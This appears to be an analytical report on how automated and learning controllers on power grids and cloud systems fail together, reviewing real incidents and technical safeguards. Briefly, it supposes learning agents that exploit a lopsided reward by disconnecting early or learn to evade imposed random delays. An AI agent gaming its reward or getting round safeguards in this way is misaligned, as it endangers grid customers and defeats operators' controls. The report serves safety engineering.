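European grids run at 50 hertz, and a higher frequency means generation exceeds demand. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, traces the problem to requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006. Generators on Germany's low-voltage network, including solar panels, had to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The rule was sensible for a single rooftop, because cutting generation is the right response to a surplus, and there was very little solar power at the time.

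By 2011, solar capacity had grown so much that about 9 gigawatts could have shut down abruptly on a sunny day, according to the German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services*. The reserve for the whole connected European grid could cover only 3 gigawatts. A modest surplus of power could therefore have become a shortage far larger than the reserve, through the same overcorrection as in the earlier worked example.

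Engineers found this hazard through studies rather than a blackout. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by the German network technology forum FNN, proposed two main corrections. Some solar inverters could reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. Others could still cut off abruptly, but at frequencies that differed by inverter type. If the cut-offs for 9 gigawatts of solar power were spread evenly over 1 hertz, for example, a rise of 0.1 hertz within that range would disconnect 0.9 gigawatts instead of all 9.

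The repair was slow because a technician had to visit most of the inverters. FNN counted about 315,000 systems larger than 10 kilowatts and estimated that retrofitting them would take three years and cost €65 million to €175 million. An ordinance requiring the work took effect in July 2012. About 200,000 systems had new settings by August 2014, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). The older systems now switch off at different frequencies, according to pv Europe's *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out*, and newer ones reduce their output gradually.

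A further study found that wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would also disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz. Every one of these disconnections would deepen the power shortage, whereas the first few at 50.2 hertz help by reducing a surplus. The German government extended the ordinance to cover about 21,000 of these plants.

### Data centres in Virginia

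In northern Virginia, similar protective rules have disconnected large amounts of real demand. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried three times at each end to reconnect it. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second and cut the local voltage to 25–40% of normal.

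About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand then left the grid. It came from 60 data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. The data centres' own controls, not the utility's equipment, disconnected them, moving them to backup power to protect the computers and cooling equipment.

A data centre's batteries can cover one short dip, after which many designs return to the grid automatically. But the controls at some data centres also count dips, and typically switch the site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

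NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and the counting rule. Its timings show that the outcome also depended on the exact settings. No more than four of the six dips fell within any one minute, so a rule requiring five would not have triggered. If the line equipment had waited more than a minute between rounds of attempts, no three dips would have fallen within a minute.

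The grid coped well. Its frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the high voltage down by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. A similar event followed in February 2025. PJM, the regional grid operator, puts that loss at about 1,500 megawatts, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 megawatts, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

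The third event, on 22 July 2026, was more than twice as large, at about 3,800 megawatts. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. At 07:56:09 a line disconnected after one of its conductors pulled loose, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. On each attempt to reconnect the line, the grid's protection cleared the fault within a twentieth of a second. At 07:56:33, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power.

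The voltage rose because the lines were suddenly carrying much less power. At 07:57:40, the high voltage caused data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Some sites had disconnected to protect themselves, and this created the disturbance that made others do the same. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

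Some details may change, because the two losses add up to more than the total and PJM's readings show almost the whole drop by 07:56:45, nearly a minute before the later disconnections in Dominion's timeline. The underlying problem is clearer. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centres were disconnecting too early after a fault the grid had handled correctly. He compared them with wind and solar inverters, whose settings were once similarly sensitive. US regulators had ordered reliability standards for these loads on 16 July, six days before the event.

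### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, protective disconnections did bring down a grid. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnects across five provinces, including Segovia and Huelva |
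| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three disconnections removed 2,010 megawatts of generation in 20 seconds, equal to about 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of Spanish demand that Digital Substation reports as lost. Portugal also lost its entire supply, another 5,900 megawatts. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

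The failure spread through high voltage instead of overloaded lines. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth in the grid without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. When the voltage in Spain rose too high, generators disconnected to prevent damage and stopped absorbing reactive power. The voltage then rose further, and more generators disconnected.

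Several things had already made the grid less able to withstand a rise in voltage. Earlier that day, operators had successfully damped swings in the grid, but the measures they used also raised the voltage. Many renewable plants kept a fixed ratio between their real and reactive power, so they did not respond when the voltage changed. Some conventional generators gave less voltage support than the rules required. Operators also had to switch the reactors that absorb reactive power by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

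The margin between normal operation and disconnection was also very small. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Power Magazine reports that some generators had lower thresholds than the rules allowed, and that some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. The controllers on these generators were set incorrectly but probably worked as configured.

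The grid's last defence was automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to stop the frequency from falling. It worked as planned but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power.

ENTSO-E found no single cause of the Iberian blackout, and none of the factors it identifies is a learning controller. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, also rejects the popular explanations that Spain had too much renewable energy or too little inertia. Inertia is the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency.

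### Amazon's three identical programs

The clearest case of conflict comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing company that rents out computing power. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure on 19 and 20 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book.

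AWS updated those addresses automatically. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan for which addresses to list, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies ran independently in separate locations so that updates could continue if one failed.

Shortly before 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied the latest and started deleting old ones. At the same moment, the delayed Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, because it had checked the plan's age only at the start. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which was now in use.

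The deletion left DynamoDB's main address record empty and put the system in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand. They finished at 2:25 a.m.

Each Enactor had followed its instructions. The flaw appeared only when two copies ran with a particular difference in timing, so testing a single copy could not have revealed it. AWS had added the extra copies for reliability, but they also made the conflict possible.

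The disruption lasted another 12 hours, for other reasons. The program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connection to many of them during the failure. It then tried to restore all those connections at once, and so much work piled up that tasks expired before it could finish them. Engineers had to limit new requests and restart parts of the system.

Later, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. The results alternated between failure and success, so the system kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back. The extra load slowed the checks, which made the system remove still more capacity. The event had begun as a conflict and was now an overload and an oscillation. Engineers stopped the removals at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic response.

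### The American outages of November 2026

Two large failures on consecutive days in November 2026 led to speculation that AI was responsible. On 12 November, Microsoft's email and other office services failed worldwide for almost 24 hours. The next day, US aviation officials stopped all departures nationwide.

Microsoft's failure was an ordinary cascade. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports that, according to Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, a July update introduced a software defect into the servers that direct traffic to the company's services. The defect caused no problems for more than three months. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they mostly used weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

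About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, to the servers that also handled email. Nearly 14% of those servers' capacity was already out of service for another reason, which gave each remaining server about 16% more work. The servers could have handled that increase alone, but combined with the Teams traffic, it triggered the defect.

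As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the others, as designed. According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage*, this normally keeps services running but made this outage worse. At worst, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If all the traffic had continued, the remaining fifth would have received about five times their usual share.

The aviation failure began when a new communications device in El Dorado, Arkansas, flooded the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) ageing network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the instability reached 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Flights stopped from about 3:30 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time.

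The parties disagree about the cause. L3Harris, the contractor, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. According to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, the device's manufacturer says that it worked as L3Harris had configured it and that L3Harris had enabled a feature it did not need. In Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), FAA chief Bryan Bedford says that a fault in a fibre-optic line had prevented the device from being set up properly and that the technician forced the change through. Technicians had installed the same device at least 68 times without trouble, according to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress*. This suggests that the failure depended on an unusual combination of conditions.

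No one directly involved blames AI. Microsoft said its outage was unrelated to cyberattacks or AI agents, and Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that officials and companies attributed many of that month's outages to misconfigurations, faulty updates and technical errors, and played down the idea that AI agents had caused them.

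Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated an unnamed expert's theory that AI programs that rewrite their own code were overwhelming older systems, but Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* notes that he offered no technical evidence. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in so short a time were unlikely to be a coincidence, and suggested a shared supplier, update or dependency, such as AI. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford University, thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind the failures but could not rule it out.

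Microsoft and the FAA were investigating their own failures, and Microsoft's findings were preliminary, but their explanations are specific and unrelated to each other. In the FAA case, the contractor and the manufacturer each had a strong reason to blame something other than themselves, yet neither blamed AI.

AI may have contributed indirectly to other outages that month. *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked a disruption at the National Security Agency to patches for a flaw found using AI. Faster discovery of flaws pressures many organisations to update their systems at once. Failures could cluster as a result, but the cause would be people making hurried changes rather than learning agents reacting to one another.

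### Did the controllers interact, learn or malfunction?

| Event | Pattern | How controllers interacted | Did each behave as designed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 50.2 hertz (found in 2011) | Potential simultaneous disconnection | Through the grid's frequency | Yes; the rule itself was the hazard |
| Virginia, July 2024 | Simultaneous disconnection | Line equipment triggered data centres' counting rule | Yes |
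| Virginia, July 2026 | Simultaneous disconnection in two waves | Early departures raised the voltage for other sites | Apparently, though findings are preliminary |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Cascade of protective disconnections | Through high voltage | Partly; some settings broke the rules |
| AWS, October 2025 | Conflict, then overload and oscillation | Two programs changed the same records | Each followed its instructions, which contained a flaw |
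| Microsoft, November 2026 | Ordinary cascade | Rerouting moved load between servers | Rerouting did; the servers had a defect |
| FAA, November 2026 | Message flood, possibly a conflict | Old and new network devices | Disputed |

None of these accounts describes a controller that learned. The German inverters and the counting rule in Virginia had fixed thresholds, and AWS's programs followed written instructions.

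That record is only weak evidence that learning agents are safe, because very few of them control infrastructure. The largest known group is the 67 agents that set speed limits in Tennessee. Even if they have caused no system-level failure since March 2024, that would still be consistent with a true rate of about one a year, by the statistical rule used earlier for blackouts. Investigators could also miss a learning agent in a customer's equipment, since NERC discovered the data centres' counting rule only by talking to their owners.

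### From fixed rules to learning agents

The mechanisms behind these failures should also apply to learning agents, although the outages can't show how often such agents would fail. The German inverters would have been just as dangerous if a neural network had learned the 50.2 hertz threshold, because the danger was that many devices would respond to the same signal in the same way and together exceed the reserve. A learning agent could also cause a failure like the one at AWS by acting on an outdated observation and overwriting a newer decision.

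Learning could still remove a shared threshold, because agents that train at different sites on different data may learn different responses, much as German inverters now have different cut-offs. Suppose 1,000 data centres each draw 3 megawatts, and the voltage dips to 89% of normal. If all disconnect below 90%, the grid loses 3,000 megawatts of demand. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 80% and 90%, only about 100 disconnect and the grid loses 300 megawatts.

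This variety helps only if the disturbance is mild. A dip to 79% would disconnect every site in either case. The dips in Virginia in 2024 went far below that, so varied voltage thresholds would have made little difference. Varying the number of dips each site tolerated would have helped more.

What an agent learns also depends on its reward. Moving to backup power keeps a data centre's computers running, while staying connected risks an interruption. An agent rewarded only for keeping the computers on has the lopsided reward from the stay-or-disconnect game, and could learn to disconnect even earlier than today's rules require. Virginia has had only three of these large events in about two years, so an agent would have to learn mostly in a simulator. It could learn to allow for other sites' reactions only if the simulator included them.

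Training can also create a shared threshold that nobody wrote down. A supplier may train one policy and copy it to every customer, as the Tennessee team did for its gantries, so that every copy responds identically to identical readings. For example, a policy might tolerate low voltage or high frequency alone but disconnect when both occur on a hot day, because that combination came before equipment damage in its training data. The designers might not know that the policy had learned this.

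Germany's threshold was in a published requirement, and engineers could count the systems that followed it, but the danger still took about five years to become clear. A learned threshold would be much harder to find. If a policy uses ten readings, a tester who tries ten values of each must check 10 billion combinations, and a dangerous response may also depend on the order in which the readings arrive.

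Learning agents might also anticipate one another, which controllers with simple fixed thresholds cannot do. In July 2026, some data centres disconnected from the grid only after earlier disconnections had raised the voltage. An agent that learned this pattern might disconnect at the first voltage dip to avoid the high voltage that would follow. If many agents did the same, the two waves of disconnections would merge into one larger loss of load. This is a hypothesis, and none of the Virginia investigations provides evidence for it.

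Learned policies may be easier to correct once someone finds the problem. A supplier that can update its devices remotely could replace a dangerous policy overnight, whereas Germany needed years of visits to individual solar systems. But the same update could give every device a new shared weakness, and a gradual release might not reveal it. Microsoft released its July update over several weeks and saw no problems, because the conditions that triggered the defect did not arise until November.

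## Which technical safeguards prevent collective failures, and what do they cost?

No single safeguard prevents every kind of collective failure. Mathematical conditions can rule out oscillation in a simplified model of a grid, and safety filters can block many overloads, but neither stops a company from withholding power or a thousand devices from disconnecting at once. Most safeguards also reduce performance somewhat, and researchers have tested few of them on groups of learning agents.

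### A penalty that rises with violations

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers fix the penalty for unsafe behaviour in advance. In constrained learning, the algorithm adjusts it during training. Designers choose a cost to limit, such as the number of overloads, and a budget d for its average total per episode. The algorithm then looks for the policy π and penalty weight λ that solve

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

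J_R is the expected reward and J_C the expected cost. While the average cost is above the budget, λ rises and the penalty for unsafe actions grows. Once the cost is below the budget, λ falls again.

A limit on average cost can still allow rare catastrophes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a safety cost of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times the budget. An algorithm that limits only the average treats this policy the same as one with a cost of 10 in every episode. On a grid, an average limit of 1 megawatt-hour of unmet demand a day would allow a blackout of 10,000 megawatt-hours every 27 years. *SteinGate* (2026) also objects that many safe runs can offset a rare catastrophe in the average.

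A limit on the average restricts rare events a little. Jin notes that if the average cost is at most ξ/κ, the chance of exceeding ξ is at most 1/κ. To guarantee a chance of at most one in a thousand, designers would have to hold the average to a thousandth of the level they want to avoid. Jin considers average limits suitable for things like battery wear, but for grid frequency recommends limits that no run may break. These are harder to compute and make policies more cautious.

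Tetteh and Fleming trained simulated robots to navigate around hazards, using five standard algorithms on three tasks. In the worst tenth of episodes, safety violations averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the allowed limit. One algorithm stayed within the limit on average in one task, but violations in its worst tenth of episodes still averaged 5.6 times the limit, and it earned about a ninth of the best algorithms' reward. They then tried four stricter approaches, including some that penalised the worst episodes directly, but rewards fell almost to zero before the worst tenth came within the limit.

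Similar methods worked on simulated running tasks, where safe episodes were common and still earned high rewards. A grid with little margin may be more like the navigation tasks, because a larger penalty cannot produce a safe policy if the equipment does not allow one.

Results from multi-agent systems are also mixed. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) describes agents that defend a simulated computer network. Adding a rising penalty to one MAPPO design cut catastrophic episodes from 3.5% to zero but lowered the average reward. Giving extra weight to the worst episodes without adding a constraint led to catastrophes in 9% of episodes, compared with 1.5% for plain MAPPO. In the power-grid benchmark, constrained agents kept the grid running for far less time than unconstrained ones.

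Constrained learning addresses harm that the reward leaves out, but only if the constraint covers the whole system. For example, fifteen car chargers can each stay within their own limits and still overload a transformer together.

### Controllers that cannot overcorrect

In the earlier worked example, n identical controllers were stable only if 0 < n g < 2. On a real network, each device affects some voltages more than others. Engineers describe this with a matrix X, whose entries give the change in voltage at each connection point per unit of reactive power at each other point. Suppose each controller multiplies its local voltage error by a gain and changes its reactive power by that amount in the opposite direction. If K is the diagonal matrix of gains, the errors v follow

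v(next) = (I − XK) v

where I is the identity matrix. The errors die away if every eigenvalue of XK lies strictly between 0 and 2. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales one particular pattern of errors.)

For example, suppose a unit of reactive power changes the voltage by 1 at the device and by 0.5 at its neighbour. A controller with a gain of 1.5, acting alone, multiplies the error by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 at each step, so the error shrinks. If both devices use that gain and start with equal errors, each point also receives half of its neighbour's correction. The factor becomes 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, and the errors grow. If both devices use the same gain, they are stable together only when it is below 4/3.

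In *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, Dong and Cui (2026) let controllers keep learning in service but confine their gains to a range that satisfies this condition. Each controller briefly holds its gain fixed and records its own voltage. It uses only that record to calculate how a different gain would change voltage errors across the network, then adjusts its gain. This is possible because, in the simplified model, power at point A affects the voltage at point B exactly as much as power at B affects the voltage at A. For this task, the method solves the credit assignment problem without any communication.

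Dong and Cui simulated 30 days on a standard network with 33 connection points. Voltages were outside the normal limits for 0.9 minutes a day on average, compared with 20.8 minutes when the gains stayed fixed. A combined measure of voltage errors and control effort fell by 41%.

The controllers can learn without a map of the network, but someone who knows the network has to set the safe range of gains. Setting it as if every connection point already had a controller would keep the network stable as customers join, but control would be weaker in the meantime. This would avoid the problem in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where a setting that was safe for three batteries was unsafe for six.

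Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, extend the guarantee to neural networks. Each controller i computes a target φᵢ for its reactive power and moves a fraction ε of the way towards it at each step. The network is stable if, for any two sets of voltages v and v′,

Σ (φᵢ(v) − φᵢ(v′)) (vᵢ − vᵢ′) ≤ 0

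and

ε < min{1, 2 / (1 + L²‖X‖²)}

Under the first condition, the controllers' combined response to rising voltages must not push them up further. One controller may break this rule if others compensate, but they must communicate to do so. In the second condition, L is the steepness of the controllers' response and ‖X‖ measures how strongly reactive power affects voltage. Raising L‖X‖ from 2 to 10 lowers the limit on ε from 0.4 to 0.02, so corrections take many more steps.

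Yuan and colleagues built the first condition into the structure of the neural networks, so training cannot violate it. They trained the networks by having them imitate optimal decisions, not by reinforcement learning. On a model of a university campus grid with 13 solar generators, the controllers reduced a combined measure of voltage errors and power losses by 67.5% without communication and by 70.6% with full communication. An optimiser with data on the whole network reduced it by 80.8%. The researchers attribute the gap partly to missing information and partly to the stability condition, which also rules out some stable controllers.

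Both proofs use a simplified linear model of the grid. They show that voltages settle, or stay within some bound when demand fluctuates, but not that the voltages stay within legal limits. They also cover only continuous adjustments, so a controller that satisfies all their conditions could still disconnect at the same threshold as its neighbours.

### Checking each action before it takes effect

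A safety filter, or shield, checks the policy's actions and replaces unsafe ones before they reach the equipment. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes one built for a single agent on a simulated 14-substation grid. The filter simulates the proposed action one step ahead and substitutes a cautious alternative if a line would exceed its limit.

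Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. A PPO agent survived for 188 steps on average with the filter and 164 without it. A random agent with the filter survived for only 102. Malik presents the filter as enforcing safety regardless of the policy's quality, but the random agent's result contradicts this. One likely reason is that actions can each pass a one-step check but together lead to a state with no safe action left.

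Filters that check each agent separately can also allow actions that are unsafe together. Suppose a line has 10 megawatts to spare and two agents each propose to add 8. Each agent's filter checks its proposal as if the other agent will do nothing, so both proposals pass and the line receives 16. A central filter could check the proposals together, but it would need all of them before any took effect.

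The alternative is to divide the margin in advance and let each agent add up to 5 megawatts. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the general condition that every combination of locally permitted actions must be safe. But the filters then block some safe combinations, such as one agent adding 8 megawatts and the other 2. If n agents share a margin equally, the local limits allow only n!/nⁿ of the safe combinations, which is half for two agents, 9% for four and 0.04% for ten.

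Sometimes no agent can guarantee safety alone. In a line of cars, for example, a driver cannot prevent the car behind from running into them. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses this example and gives each agent a condition to maintain. Each agent's safety filter relies on the other agents to maintain their conditions, so one faulty car, or one from a manufacturer that never adopted the scheme, removes the guarantee.

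A filter also prevents only the harms its check can detect. The simulated washing machines' check of local voltage before starting was useful because that voltage partly reflected what other machines were doing. A filter that checks only line loads would usually approve withholding. It would also approve a thousand disconnections if each were harmless alone.

### One action at a time

Agents cannot make conflicting changes if only one of them may act at each step. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a design based on this principle. Whenever a line exceeds 95% of its capacity, an agent at each substation proposes a rearrangement, and a coordinator selects one proposal.

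Some substation agents learned with PPO, while others simulated every option one step ahead and proposed the best one. The coordinator either learned or followed a fixed rule that prioritized the most overloaded substation. The table shows survival on test data. In the columns with outages, the simulator also disconnected lines at random for four hours at a time.

| Who proposes | Who selects | 5 substations, outages | 14 substations, no outages | 14 substations, outages |
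|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (doing nothing) | – | 9% | 19% | 4% |
| One PPO agent for the whole grid | – | 100% | 84% | 6% |
| One simulation of every option | – | 82% | 96% | 8% |
| Learned agents | Fixed rule | 75% | 19% | Not tested |
| Learned agents | Learned coordinator | 98% | 93% | 14% |
| Simulating agents | Learned coordinator | 100% | 97% | 11% |

On five substations without outages, every design except doing nothing scored 100%.

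The 14-substation grid ran no longer with learned agents and a fixed-rule coordinator than with no control. The same rule reached 85% with simulating agents, so the problem seems to be combining it with agents that are still learning, perhaps because an agent learns only from the times the coordinator selects it. Van der Sar and colleagues' success with a fixed order of action on five substations may therefore not carry over to larger grids.

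Learned coordinators did much better, but even the best design lasted only about four of the 28 days in the hardest test. Each design's score comes from the best of up to ten training runs. Training the simulating agents' coordinator for the hardest test took so much computing that only two of the ten runs finished.

The design removes direct conflicts by making every region depend on one program. If this coordinator fails, no region can act, and if it has learned a bad policy, every region is affected. It also makes changes one at a time. In the grid benchmark described earlier, an overloaded line disconnects after about three steps, so a coordinator could make roughly three changes in time. If four distant regions each needed a change at once, one would probably wait too long. De Mol and colleagues did not test the loss of the coordinator, and their substation agents received data from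 the whole grid, so the design keeps little of the resilience of local control.

### Limits on the size and speed of actions

Designers can also restrict what an agent can do. De Mol and colleagues removed every arrangement in which the loss of a single line would cut off part of a substation. This reduced the possible actions on the 14-substation grid from 178 to 73 and made learning easier and safer.

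*Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) combined three restrictions on ten agents that had to stabilize a simulated grid after a short circuit. Each agent controlled the energy storage beside one generator. It had a hard ceiling on its power and a penalty for changing its output sharply, and it began by imitating a fixed-rule controller. The agents trained with a central critic but operated without a coordinator, each using its own readings and the frequencies of two closely linked generators.

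They stabilised the grid in all 24 trials, nine of which involved faults absent from their training. On average they did so 72% faster than a central fixed-rule controller and used a seventh to a fourteenth as much power. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the restrictions, and 24 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%.

Such limits reduce overshoot and the damage from any one mistake, which is also why operators with few options steadied RAND's simulated grid. But they also slow useful corrections, and many devices can still cause a large change together while each stays within its limit. For example, 100,000 car chargers that can each change their demand by only 1 kilowatt a minute can together shift demand by 100 megawatts a minute.

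### Random delays and varied policies

Random timing can stop controllers from all responding to the same reading. In the worked example, three controllers that each removed 80% of a voltage error made it grow by 40% per step. Suppose that each now acts at random on one step in three. The chances that none, one, two or all three act are 8/27, 12/27, 6/27 and 1/27, and the average squared change in the error is

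(8 × 1² + 12 × 0.2² + 6 × 0.6² + 1 × 1.4²) / 27 = 0.47

The square root is 0.68, so a typical error shrinks by about a third per step. This is much slower than taking turns, which removes more than 99% of the error in three steps, but the one-in-three rule needs no schedule. It does require a rough idea of how many controllers there are, because with ten controllers the same rule would make the error grow again.

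Random delays lower peak charging demand only if they are long compared with the charging time. If every car charges for two hours, spreading the start times over eight hours means that about a quarter of the cars charge at once. Spreading them over ten minutes makes demand rise more gradually but leaves the same peak. The delay also has to be outside the agent's control, since an agent rewarded for a low bill would learn to avoid it. Delays do not suit equipment that must respond to a fault within a fraction of a second.

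Giving agents different policies reduces the risk that they all make the same mistake. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models failing on the same inputs. Their report concerns language-model agents within one organisation, but the reasoning applies to any policy copied across agents.

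Suppose ten equal groups of devices supply a grid that can survive the loss of three. In a rare kind of storm, each group's policy has a 5% chance of wrongly disconnecting it. If all ten use the same policy, the chance of a blackout is 5%. If they use ten policies that fail independently, the chance that four or more groups disconnect is 0.1%.

Real policies would not be fully independent, because suppliers may train them in the same simulator, with the same omissions. Ten policies also cost more to build and test than one. Variety can also cause miscoordination, as it did for the simulated drivers who had learned American and Indian rules. The safest approach is to vary the points at which devices disconnect but keep common rules for how they cooperate.

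### Falling back on fixed rules

An agent can hand control to a simple fixed rule when its readings look unfamiliar or messages stop arriving. This limits how far one agent's errors can spread to its neighbours. But a fixed rule can be wrong for the conditions. Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, cite the Iberian blackout, in which standard measures against oscillations in the grid also raised the voltage. They conclude that established procedures can do harm if they ignore the grid's current state. They propose instead a learning agent that weighs line loads and oscillations together, which they tested on a grid with nine connection points. A fixed rule that also checked the voltage might have helped in Spain too.

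A fallback that triggers everywhere at once can amount to a coordinated shutdown. Something close to this has happened with fixed-rule controllers, when dozens of data centres in Virginia switched to backup power, their own safe state, at almost the same moment.

A faulty update, the failure of a supplier's server or a disturbance that was absent from training could trigger many learning agents' fallbacks at once. Suppose 400 batteries each supply 1 megawatt to a grid with 300 megawatts in reserve, and their fallback rule is to stop. The reserve can easily cover the loss of one battery, but if a server they all depend on fails, the grid loses 400 megawatts, which is 100 more than the reserve can replace.

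Fallbacks could also spread from agent to agent. When one agent switches to a fixed rule, its neighbours' readings change, which may trigger their fallbacks too. As in the CASCADE model, the number of fallbacks would tend to grow if each one triggered more than one other on average.

A better rule would keep each battery running and responding to local frequency and voltage, which it can measure without a server. If the batteries must stop, reducing their output over 20 minutes would remove 20 megawatts a minute and give operators time to start other plants. Operators could also treat all devices that share a trigger as one component under the N-1 criterion. In this example, no more than 300 megawatts of batteries could then depend on the same server. Returning to normal needs similar care, because a simultaneous restart can cause a new peak. None of the experiments above tests what happens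 when many learning agents fall back together.

### Testing the group

Reid and colleagues argue for joint testing because "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The test must include the policies that will share the network and at least as many agents as engineers expect, because overcorrection, crowded transformers and the stay-or-disconnect game all get worse as the group grows.

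The agents' actions must also change the simulated system during the test. Al-Refai and colleagues report that in earlier studies, neural networks closely matched a good controller's decisions on recorded data, yet could not stabilise a simulated grid when they controlled every generator. In operation, even a small error changes the next reading for every agent, an effect that tests on recorded data do not capture.

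Ordinary simulation rarely produces the most important events, so testers need to create them deliberately. Suppose a certain double line failure occurs on one day in 1,000. Testers simulate 1,000 days that all include it, and the grid collapses on 20 of them. The estimated rate of such collapses is 0.02 × 0.001, or one in 50,000 days (about 137 years). Random sampling would need around 50,000 simulated days to produce one. The estimate depends on knowing how often the failure really occurs, and the method cannot cover a failure that nobody thought of. Such tests can give very different results from tests in normal conditions. In Malik's results, the unfiltered agent survived 164 steps in normal conditions but fewer than 50, on average, after a forced line failure.

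In a trial without control authority, agents receive live data and record what they would do, while the existing system stays in charge. This exposes them to real sensor faults and unusual conditions at no risk to customers. But the agents cannot react to one another, because none of their actions takes effect. Engineers can still detect some combined errors by adding up the recorded actions. If three controllers each recommend an 8-volt correction to a 10-volt error, each recommendation looks sensible alone, but together they total 24 volts and would overshoot by 14. To find out what the agents would do next, engineers have to feed the combined actions into a simulator.

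Staged rollout then gives real control to a few agents and adds more over time. Reid and colleagues recommend this gradual approach, but they assume that one organisation controls all the agents, which is seldom true of a grid. At each stage, the devices running a new policy should together supply or draw less power than the grid can safely lose. Each stage should also last long enough to include difficult conditions, because Microsoft's defective update caused no trouble for three months.

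A successful early stage is weak evidence about later ones, because some failures appear only above a certain number of agents. Slow recovery from small disturbances can be an early sign of these failures. In the voltage example, an engineer who noticed that two controllers overshot before settling would have a reason to reduce the gains before connecting a third.

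## What do laws and grid rules require of AI controllers?

As of 5 December 2026, no general rule in the EU or the United States appears to require testing AI controllers from different suppliers together before they share a network. AI laws apply to one system at a time. Grid connection rules do address the combined behavior of many devices, but regulators wrote them for equipment whose responses stay fixed.

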